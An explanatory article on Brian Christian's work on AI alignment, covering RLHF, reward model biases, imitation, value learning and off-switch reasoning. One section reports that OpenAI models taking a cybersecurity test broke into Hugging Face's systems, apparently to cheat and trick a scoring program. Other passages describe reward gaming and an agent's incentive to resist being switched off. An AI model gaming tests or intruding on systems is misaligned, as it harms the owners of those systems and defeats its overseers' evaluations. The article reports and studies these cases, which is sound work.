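# Brian Christian's website and writing on the alignment problem

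## Brian Christian, the website and how machines learn preferences

Brian Christian is an American author and researcher who writes about computing and how it affects human life. Much of his recent work concerns the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want and intend. He first approached it as a writer, through interviews and reported cases, and later as a scientist, measuring and experimenting on the models that AI developers use to represent human preferences. His website, brianchristian.org, presents his books, research papers and public speaking.

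### Books and career

Christian has written three books. *The Most Human Human* (2011) recounts his experience competing against chatbots in an annual Turing test contest, where judges exchange text messages with people and programs and try to tell which is which. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with Griffiths, takes methods that computer scientists use when time and memory are limited and applies them to everyday decisions, such as choosing a parking spot or organizing an inbox. *The Alignment Problem* (2020) tells the history of machine learning through the people who saw it going wrong and set out to fix it.

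Christian has long collaborated with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, co-author of his second book. The University of Oxford's profile *Brian Christian* lists a conference paper they published in 2006, ten years before the book. Christian returned to full-time research in 2023, when he began a doctorate in Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab under the psychologist Christopher Summerfield. He finished it in 2026 with the thesis *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, recommended £29,700 (about $37,903) toward the degree, hoping that research on human preferences would help align AI systems with human values.

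Since 2026 Christian has been a Research Fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, after six years as an affiliate. CHAI's notice *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) called him a "longstanding CHAI participant" and named sixteen researchers connected to the center whose work appears in the book. One of them, CHAI's founder Stuart Russell, also wrote a blurb for it. Christian was reporting on the field from inside one of its main institutions, which gave him unusual access but made him less than neutral.

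### What the website holds

Most of the site is about Christian's books. Each book has a page with a description, awards and lines of praise. These pages are meant to introduce the books and sell them, and contain little of the books' arguments.

Christian's biography, *Bio / Contact*, has short passages on him as a researcher, writer, software developer and speaker. It names magazines that have published his writing, including *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*, and places where he has lectured, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it does not list the essays or lectures themselves. The closest thing to such a list is an events page, *Recent Public Appearances*, in a copy of the site from April 2024. It lists sixteen engagements between April 2016 and June 2018, with hosts, places and dates but no titles, texts or recordings.

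Christian's talks and interviews are available elsewhere. Leigh Bureau, the agency that books his lectures, has a page titled *Brian Christian* that describes a talk based on *The Alignment Problem*. The talk covers, among other things, who would get to decide which values go into an AI system. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) is an interview of more than two and a half hours on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. Its parts on imitation, inference and uncertainty deal with value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour or judgments instead of having people specify it by hand.

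The website's *Research* page is the most useful one for readers interested in alignment. It contains a statement of interests, a record of academic posts and a list of thirteen publications, and refers readers to Google Scholar for the rest. In the statement, Christian describes two lines of work: formal models of how people think and formal models of what they value. The listed papers cover a wider range, including a response to a US government request for comment on AI accountability, studies of how learning changes as children grow up, and a paper on a decision puzzle named after the physicist Richard Feynman. Three large collaborations on the list need describing here because the rest of Christian's research on alignment takes a different direction.

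### Personhood credentials, epistemic risks and CogGym

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Christian is one of the paper's 32 authors but not one of the fifteen marked as primary. The proposal's two requirements are that an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and that the holder appears under a different pseudonym at every service, so that the issuer and the services cannot link the holder's activity across services, even if they collude. For example, a state could offer one credential to each holder of a tax number, and an anonymous forum could then allow one verified account per credential.

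The scheme assumes that AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues believed was true in 2024. Even if both assumptions hold, a credential proves only that some person obtained it, and its owner can still hand the account to a bot. The limit of one credential per person stops that owner from running ten thousand bot accounts. The scheme addresses people's misuse of AI, and it would be needed even if every AI system did exactly what its user intended.

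*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which Christian wrote with 29 co-authors, reviews the ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. These include persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to machines, and feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on an ever narrower pool of ideas. The paper's discussion of persuasion includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user whatever the merits, which Christian has also studied experimentally.

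The third paper bears more directly on human preferences, since it tests how well language models can predict human judgments. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published cognitive science papers into a common format and gave them to 50 AI models. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves or whether an act is morally permissible. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times on every item and compared its average answers with those of the original human participants, instead of marking it right or wrong.

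Their measure is R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 means that the model's answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text and 0.43 on video. When Wu and colleagues split the human participants at random into two halves and compared the halves, R² was much higher, at 0.93 on text and 0.92 on video, after a standard correction for the smaller groups.

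The team reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to check whether the gap came from sloppy data or faulty conversion. The new human averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap looks real, at least on those experiments. Another possible explanation is that the models reason better than people. The evidence against this is weaker, because only 11 experiments came with accuracy scores. People averaged 0.79 on those and Gemini 0.73, a difference small enough to be chance. The models date from April 2024 to April 2026, so the results don't directly cover later ones. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones matched people better, but a later release date made no clear difference on text or images after the researchers accounted for size.

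Wu and colleagues suggest that training has favoured subjects like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Answers to questions of blame or permissibility can be checked only against what people say. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to make a chatbot helpful. Most of Christian's own research is about their usual way around it.

### How a machine learns what people prefer

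The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is part of post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones for every request, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns those choices into a training signal.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. A language model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Asking for a choice avoids the inconsistency of ratings, where one person's seven out of ten may be another's five. A large project gathers many thousands of choices from many people.

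Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. They usually start with an existing language model, called the base model, and replace the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a part that outputs one number. The reward model therefore starts out with what the base model learned in training, and Christian and colleagues have tested how much of that remains.

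The people doing the comparing never supplied any scores, only choices, so fitting the model requires an assumption about how the two are connected. The standard one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and since people compare responses to the same prompt, a 2 on one prompt may not be as good as a 2 on another.

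Fitting uses the formula in reverse, going from people's choices to scores. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure calculates the probability that the current scores gave to the person's choice, then adjusts the model to raise it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen and B a 27% chance, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large if the person chose B as it is if they chose A. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen.

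In the last stage, the language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the original model. Without this penalty, the model tends to learn odd responses that score well only because nothing like them appeared in the comparisons.

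### The model of choice inside RLHF

Christian describes reward models as "rich but flawed artifacts" for expressing human preferences, and says he has been examining the model of human decision making that RLHF inverts. A psychologist's model of choice predicts what people will choose based on what they want. RLHF works backward, inferring what people want from what they chose, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the model of choice it assumes.

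The Bradley–Terry formula rests on the strong assumption that everything good or bad about a response can be put on one scale. Under this assumption, people's preferences cannot run in a circle. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time, perhaps because A is more accurate than B, B is kinder than C and C is shorter than A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair instead of 73%.

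The formula also loses any disagreement between people. A 73% preference for A might come from a crowd in which everyone leans mildly toward A, or from one in which 73% always want A and 27% always want B. The formula gives the same difference of 1 in both cases when it is fitted to the pooled choices, and a language model trained on that score will move toward A for everybody. This matters a good deal for questions about religion or politics, though hardly at all for a taste in bullet points.

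The formula allows for mistakes in people's choices, but only random ones, which are most common when two responses are close in quality. A person who cannot check a medical claim and picks the more confident answer makes a different kind of mistake, which always favors confidence. Fitting the formula to such choices treats the mistake as a preference for confidence. More comparisons of the same sort will not correct this, and the final stage of training then rewards the language model for sounding sure.

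One can reasonably defend the method without believing that people really choose this way. For many prompts, one response is plainly better and most people agree on which, so almost any sensible model of choice would rank the two correctly. RLHF has also worked well enough to become a routine part of building chatbots. The defence is weakest where errors are systematic, because training pushes a language model toward whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. Finding out how large those errors are in the reward models people actually use requires looking at the scores, not just the formula.

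## The Alignment Problem: reported cases and interviews

Christian began working full-time on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016. He drew on about a hundred interviews with researchers, on archives and on reports of systems that had gone wrong. Because he delivered the manuscript in October 2019, the language models in the book are mostly word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers, rather than the transformers behind today's chatbots. Christian told Wiblin and Harris in 2021 that a rewrite would need more about transformers.

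The book has three parts. The first covers harms that were already happening, such as gender bias in résumé-screening software and risk scores that appeared to treat Black and white defendants differently in bail and parole decisions. The second explains reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The third is about how machines might learn human norms from people, and mostly concerns value learning.

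Christian put the familiar harms first so that readers would find the later risks easier to believe, and he preferred telling stories to arguing. About half of the people he talked to disagreed with his premise that unfair parole scores and the long-term dangers of advanced AI belong to the same project. He also had little motivation to interview people who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away. The interviews are a good record of how people working on alignment thought in the late 2010s, but we can't infer from them how common those views were among AI researchers.

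Independent reviews are more useful than the praise on the book's own page. *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes a search for factual errors and omissions. Several times the reviewer thought they had found an omission, but Christian dealt with it a few pages later, and they grudgingly concluded that the book was fantastic. That is decent evidence that the technical account is accurate, though not that the interviewees were representative. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem*, a review for military lawyers, identifies a real gap in the book, which briefly mentions "killer robots" but otherwise mostly avoids autonomous weapons, where it may be very hard to work out why a system did something and who should answer for it.

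### A bicycle that rode in circles

One of Christian's favourite cases comes from a group of Danish researchers in the 1990s who wanted a program to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. If they had given it 100 points only for arriving, it would have had nothing to learn from, because a beginner who wobbles around at random almost never arrives. They therefore added points for progress toward the goal. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as fast as it could.

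The program earned points while each circle brought it closer to the goal, but lost none while moving away. If a circle were ten metres across and each metre of progress earned one point, each lap would earn 10 points and a hundred laps would earn 1,000, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. Riding in circles was also much easier than learning to ride straight.

The repair is to subtract points for moving away. More generally, give every position s a value Φ(s), such as how close it is to the goal, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′ equal to

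Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

These bonuses add up to zero whenever the program returns to where it started, so it earns nothing by going in circles. Stuart Russell was among the researchers who worked out in the 1990s how to add such bonuses without changing which behaviour is best. This makes the bonuses safe, but if the designers have chosen the wrong goal, the program will still pursue it. Christian compared fixing rewards one at a time to whack-a-mole. The last part of the book covers methods meant to avoid writing the reward by hand.

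### Imitation

The simplest alternative is to have the machine copy a person. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a military vehicle. The network received a camera image of roughly 30 by 30 pixels and learned to turn the wheel as a human driver had when the road looked similar. As Christian told Wiblin and Harris, ALVINN steered for two hours on the highway between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie without Pomerleau having to intervene. It did not control the gas or brakes or change lanes.

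A machine that learns by copying people can score well on its training examples and still be bad at recovering from its own mistakes. A human driver rarely ends up at an odd angle to the road, so the examples don't show how to recover from one. Once the machine makes a small mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call these cascading errors.

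Suppose a machine driving a car makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and never recovers. A mistake spoils every later step, so the expected number of bad steps over T steps is roughly 0.001 × T² / 2, as long as the drive is short enough that a mistake remains unlikely. That gives about 5 bad steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 20 in a drive of 200. If the machine could recover immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

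The obvious remedy is to teach the machine to recover from its mistakes. In dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell developed at Carnegie Mellon, control switches at random between the machine and a person. When the machine makes a mistake, the person's response becomes a new training example. An even simpler method for cars is to add cameras pointing slightly left and right and label their images with the steering that would bring the car back on course.

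Neither remedy helps if the person being copied is a bad example. A hiring program that copies a company's decisions from the 1990s will tend to hire the same sort of people, even if the company wants to change. Pure copying also doesn't train the machine to become better than its teacher. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned which moves to consider partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned instead to predict the moves it would choose itself after a long search, which works in Go because the rules determine who won. It found moves that human players had missed.

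Imitation has since become the first stage of building a chatbot, in which a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. In 2021 Christian expected this kind of training to reach its limits, because people talk to achieve something, not to fill in a missing word. Developers now add post-training with rewards but have kept imitation as the foundation.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

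Human imitation involves more than copying. In one set of experiments, an adult opened two latches on a clear plastic box to get food, though the first latch visibly did nothing. Chimpanzees skipped the first latch, but three-year-olds copied the useless step, and five-year-olds copied it even more. Christian's explanation is that the children assumed the adult had a reason for showing it to them. Children left out an extra movement when the adult had another visible reason for it, such as an injury.

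Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to get something similar from a machine. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The machine can then pursue that reward using ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

This can take far fewer examples than imitation, because goals are often simpler than the actions that achieve them. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng tried it in a simple driving simulator at Stanford. A list of what to do in every arrangement of traffic would be enormous, but "don't hit anything, keep moving, stay to the right unless passing" covers most of what a driver wants. Stanford researchers later used the method with a physical model helicopter. They inferred which stunt a human pilot was attempting, and the helicopter could then fly it better than the pilot had.

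Behaviour alone is never enough to identify a person's goal. A driver who stays in the right lane may like that lane, fear a fine or be about to turn off. To choose between these explanations, the machine needs a model of how people choose, as RLHF does, and the usual model assumes that people act more or less rationally. That assumption was harmless for the helicopter because the pilot's errors were clumsy attempts at an obvious stunt.

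Inferring what people want from what they look at is much more harmful when they have an addiction. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction who noticed that an app had learned to show them drinks because they stared at the pictures. Such a system will infer that this person wants more alcohol, even if they have poured away every bottle in the house. Both the staring and the pouring are behaviour, and a rational model of choice offers no good way to determine which should count for more. Christian told the University of Oxford in 2024 that computer scientists had in effect written a giant IOU: "insert actual model of human decision making here."

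By 2021, companies had begun using related methods. Christian described Twitter using rare but clear signals, such as a user uninstalling the app, to work out which everyday patterns of use were good or bad signs. This improves on counting clicks, though a user who never uninstalls an app may still wish they used it less.

### Learning from comparisons

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate or describe. For an experiment in 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and their colleagues chose one such goal, a backflip by a simulated robot. Few people can do a backflip or steer a robot through one joint by joint, and it is no easier to specify one in terms of torque and momentum.

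The robot began by wriggling at random. A person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, even if only slightly. From these choices the program estimated a reward, practised to increase it, and produced new clips for the person to compare. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that after 900 comparisons, which took about an hour, the robot was landing backflips. Each choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so by Christian's figure the person supplied at most 900 bits, less than a full-length text message holds.

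The result impressed Christian partly because the researchers had not expected it to work. He saw it as the link between the helicopter research and later work on language models, where the goal might be a good summary. Nobody can define a good summary by a few measurements such as height and speed.

The method depends on people being able to judge what they see. Christian also described a case at OpenAI in which a robot was supposed to move an object to a certain point in space, but moved it to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle. He did not count this as deception, because the training examples had never distinguished between being in the right place and appearing to be there. A second camera might have helped in a way that more comparisons from the same camera would not.

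A backflip also takes only a second or two and means the same thing to almost everyone. Christian's example at the other extreme was asking people which of two imaginary newspaper front pages from 2030 shows a happier world. People would disagree, and many would be wrong about what produces happiness.

In 2021 Christian still described using comparisons on language models as the frontier. The approach has since become routine as RLHF, and he told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that it had succeeded more than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier. The backflip could not support an endorsement that strong, because chatbots must handle requests that nobody anticipated. He added that nobody knew how well the approach would work for more capable models.

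### Machines that are unsure of their goals

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent cannot represent the possibility that its reward is wrong. If its designer reaches for the off switch, the agent treats the designer as an obstacle to earning reward. Stuart Russell and others have proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that an attempt to stop it counts as evidence that it has made a mistake.

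Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine instead lets the owner decide, and the owner always judges the action correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does better by not disabling its off switch.

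Now suppose the owner is right only a fraction q of the time. The expected value of deferring becomes 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4, which is greater than 2 only when q is above 0.6. The machine should defer only if it estimates that the owner's judgment is better than its own, and a machine that is certain it is right gains nothing by deferring. So the design's safety depends on the machine being uncertain enough about the goal and having a good model of human error.

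Christian's example of the second problem is a driver who reaches for a drink and bumps the button that turns off the autopilot. With nobody holding the wheel, the car should probably ignore the button. But a car allowed to ignore people when it thinks they are mistaken may also ignore them when they are right. Christian was very excited by goal uncertainty until he saw that it could fail badly in both directions.

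Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley applied the same idea to rewards that designers do write down. In their method, inverse reward design, the machine treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A designer who tells a robot to prefer dirt to grass may never have thought about lava. If the robot encounters lava, it should slow down or ask instead of assuming that a surface with no penalty is safe.

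Other researchers have tried to make machines avoid large or irreversible effects, which is useful when the machines lack full information about what people value. In Alex Turner's version, the machine checks whether an action would leave it able to achieve a few randomly chosen goals. In small simulated worlds, this discouraged actions like breaking a vase, even though the machine had no instructions about vases. Christian found these results encouraging but thought it was far from obvious how to scale them up to the real world.

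A system's uncertainty about facts matters, as well as its uncertainty about goals. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. Christian read the official investigation and found that the software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian. Each time it switched, it recalculated her path from scratch, whereas a human driver who couldn't tell what was ahead would have braked.

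Uber had also overridden the car's built-in automatic braking and cut the safety staff in each car from two people to one, and the one in this car was apparently distracted. As far as Christian understood, the training data contained no jaywalkers. The crash shows that a confused system can keep driving at full speed, but one crash isn't enough to tell how much each of these failures contributed.

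Goal uncertainty has had less practical influence than learning from comparisons. The usual reward model does not estimate the uncertainty in its scores. Chatbots sometimes ask users what they mean, much as Christian predicted, but they can learn to do this in post-training without any of the reasoning about mistaken goals that the off-switch argument requires.

### What Christian thought in 2021 and 2024

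Christian told Wiblin and Harris in 2021 that he was cautiously optimistic, and admitted that this might partly reflect his temperament. His main evidence was that safety research had grown quickly since 2016 and that several methods that had seemed unlikely to work had succeeded. He expected advanced AI to arrive gradually, through methods similar to existing ones. He disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where many researchers expected sudden progress and doubted that anyone could make current methods safe. He still wanted the institute to have more money and people, because ignoring it would be so harmful if it was right.

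He worried that companies might neglect safety research when it didn't help them sell products, and that the tools for understanding the inside of a neural network were about five years behind the most capable models. He was less worried about deliberate deception, which he expected only after a long period of machines doing the wrong thing because their training had not ruled it out.

Christian also thought of climate change as an alignment problem, because societies pursue measures such as profit that leave out much of what people care about. Wiblin objected that people already know about climate change and fail to stop it because some groups benefit. Christian accepted this. Such conflicts of interest seriously limit what value learning can do, because a machine that knew exactly what each person wanted would still have to choose whose preferences to satisfy. Christian had planned a tenth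 chapter about conflicting preferences but ran out of time and space.

By 2024 alignment had become an applied field, and the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States encouraged Christian. He told Hamilton that the question of whose values to use was political and would not go away. He told the University of Oxford he worried that AI might be aligned with only one part of a person. He said Americans spend about 5 billion minutes a day on TikTok, or almost two hundred waking lifetimes. The app satisfies users' impulses, and success in alignment could make the problem worse, because a system that learned better from users' choices would serve those impulses even more efficiently. The alcohol example shows that he already had this concern in 2021, but by 2024 it was more central to his thinking.

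Christian also went back to research partly because the book had left him with questions that he could no longer answer through interviews, since the researchers didn't know the answers either. One was whether rewards are fixed. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, and so values them less. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the grapes have a fixed value, which the fox tries to obtain. If people revise what they value to suit the plans they have made, their choices change the values that a machine is trying to learn by watching them.

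### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They acted without human direction and, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), were trying to cheat on the test.

Later investigators agreed on who was responsible but not on why it happened. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts. Hugging Face concluded that the models had probably guessed that the company stored the test's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the models most often joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reported that most of the models already had the correct answer but believed they also had to use the intended method, though the scoring program never checked the method.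 If OpenAI is right, a simple wish to steal the answers can't explain most of what the models did.

The incident also counts somewhat against Christian's expectation in 2021 that deception was a long way off. Hoping to trick a scoring program is closer to deception than what the robot did to satisfy a camera, although disagreement about what the models were trying to do makes this hard to judge. One break-in also doesn't show how often models behave like this, which would require counting the tests in which they could have cheated but did not.

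Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tested the idea that models cheat when a task is going badly. It used 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, none involving cheating, to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to things going badly. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how much the model cheated. This is good evidence that the pattern can cause cheating, but not that it caused the break-in, especially if most of the models already had the right answer.

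Christian lists a 2026 paper of his own on the subject, *An unexamined cause of the OpenAI Hugging Face hacking incident: Its binary performance metric*. A binary metric records only success or failure. Researchers could test whether the metric made a difference by running the same models on the same tasks, with pass-or-fail scoring in some runs and partial credit in others.

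## Measurements of reward models and of human choices

Researchers can examine a reward model's scores directly instead of waiting for a chatbot to misbehave. Few did so before 2024, because the large AI companies kept their reward models private. Then RewardBench, a public test and ranking of reward models, encouraged academics and independent developers to release their own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten models from this ranking to score every one-token answer to the same question.

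### Scoring every token

The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Nine came from the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers paired the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in a model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for a Llama model and 256,000 for a Gemma model, and sorted the tokens by score. This method, called exhaustive token search, can turn up problems that nobody thought to look for, because the tokens include word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space. It doesn't extend to longer answers, because 128,000 tokens already make more than 16 billion two-token answers.

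Two models from the same developer produced quite different lists. The 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and also gave high scores to "wonder" and "hope". The 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top.

The Llama model's top scores were close, with 3.36 for "freedom" and 3.25 for "LOVE". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference of 0.11 means people would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" about 53% of the time. They would choose it over lower-case "love", which scored 2.28, 75% of the time. Capitalizing "love" raised its score by 0.97, almost as much as the 1.08 difference between "love" and "freedom", and it's hard to see a preference for capital letters as a human value.

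The models also differed in their lowest scores, which the Gemma model gave mostly to slurs, profanity and words about violence, and the Llama model mostly to scraps of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers shaped the Gemma model's low scores and training for helpful answers shaped the Llama model's. That is a reasonable guess, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check it.

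To find out what makes reward models similar, the researchers compared the token rankings of every pair of models. Pairs with the same base model, the same developer or a similar size tended to agree more. In a regression that combined these factors with the models' positions on RewardBench, position explained most of the agreement. The base model's own effect was weak and did not reach the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance (p < .10).

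Christian and colleagues still concluded that reward models appear to inherit biases from their base models. The regression could not establish this because ten models make only 45 pairs, each model appears in nine of them, and the three highest-ranked models were all large ones built on Gemma. This made base model, size and rank hard to separate. Establishing the cause required an experiment, which the team reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

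### Positive, negative and common words

The researchers also used two lists in which experts had rated the emotional tone of words. Positive words scored higher than negative ones as answers to the "greatest thing" question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose faster from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones.

When the models were prompted for "the worst thing ever," this pattern reversed on average, and the slope was steeper for negative words. The average difference was statistically significant, but the effect appeared in only five of the ten models, so it is not a general property of reward models.

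Christian and colleagues compare it to a framing effect in people. Given two holidays, people tend to pick the one with more striking good and bad features, whether they are asked which they prefer or which to cancel. A team that repeated the original 1993 problems failed to reproduce some of the results. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating 30 years later*, a response to that team, found that several features had become more or less attractive since 1993, and that updated versions of the problems brought the effect back.

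The framing effect could matter for how developers collect comparisons. They normally ask people which response is better, and Christian and colleagues worry that this makes reward models less sensitive at the harmful end of the scale. With only two responses, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats asking for the better response and asking for the worse one as the same question. Asking for the worse response would therefore change the reward model only if people answered the two questions inconsistently. Developers could test this by asking both questions about the same responses and training a model on each set of answers.

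The scores also favored common words. Here is the number of models, out of ten, in which more frequent words scored significantly higher:

| Question | Before accounting for emotional tone | After accounting for it |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

Positive words are more common in English, which seems to explain much of the effect for "best" but can't explain the effect for "worst", which remained in eight models. A possible cause is that the reward model keeps some of the base model's preference for likely words. If so, RLHF could make chatbots more generic than people want, though the researchers did not test for this.

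### Comparing the scores with people's rankings

We can't judge from scores alone whether a reward model is wrong, since people also disagree about the greatest thing ever. To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia topics (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,300 items. The site turns these comparisons into ratings with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rank players.

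The researchers scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average τ between models and users was 0.29, and individual models ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The average between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models did so for about 78%.

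The models' rankings were therefore closer to one another than to the users', but they still differed considerably. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Agreement with the users was especially poor for their hundred lowest items, with a τ of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for their hundred highest. The users ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

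Some of the gap probably comes from how the question was posed. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The universe is a sensible choice when a website shows pictures of it and sliced bread side by side, but "unconditional love" is a more natural reply to someone who asks about the greatest thing ever. The users were also volunteers who did not represent any population, and they had no particular incentive to answer honestly.

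We also don't know how high τ could have been. Christian and colleagues had no data on individual EloEverything users, so they could not compare one half of the users with the other, as Wu and colleagues did with their participants. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the average τ of 0.29 how much of human preference the models missed.

The most worrying results concern groups of people. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Words for Black and gay people also appeared near the bottom in the search over single tokens. Christian and colleagues argue that the reward model learns to penalize the names of groups, even on their own, because those names often appear in responses that people reject as hateful.

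A search for longer answers gives this some support. It started with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score from the smaller Gemma model. The word "Jews" appeared in very low-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing" questions. If the model had learned that Jews are bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. A low score on that question is desirable, but low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid harmless questions about Jewish history.

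Whether that happens is unknown. The study did not include training a chatbot with any of these reward models, and chatbots rarely answer in one word. The drift penalty in RLHF may also rule out odd high-scoring answers. For the "greatest thing" question, for example, the search found the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it, which scored 9.45, compared with 4.56 for "LOVE". Taken literally, this difference means that people would choose that answer over "LOVE" more than 99% of the time.

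Reward models also show biases when they score answers longer than one word. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases related to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models. Adjusting the reward models after training reduced the simpler biases without making the models' scores worse overall, but other biases were harder to correct this way.

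### How well language models predict people

Christian also co-wrote *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026), a much larger study of how post-training affects a language model's ability to predict human behavior. The team of nearly eighty assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

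The paper says that post-training reduces "alignment", by which it means resemblance to human behavior, not doing what people want. The two can conflict when, for example, most people get a logic puzzle wrong. A model that predicts their mistake resembles them more closely, but one that solves the puzzle is usually the better assistant.

Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response they gave. In one experiment, people press one key if "seaplane" is an English word and another if it isn't. The researchers had each language model assign a probability to the response the person gave, and took the negative logarithm. A probability of 80% gives 0.22 and 50% gives 0.69, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

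Post-trained models did slightly worse than their base models. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for those trained to handle images. Psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

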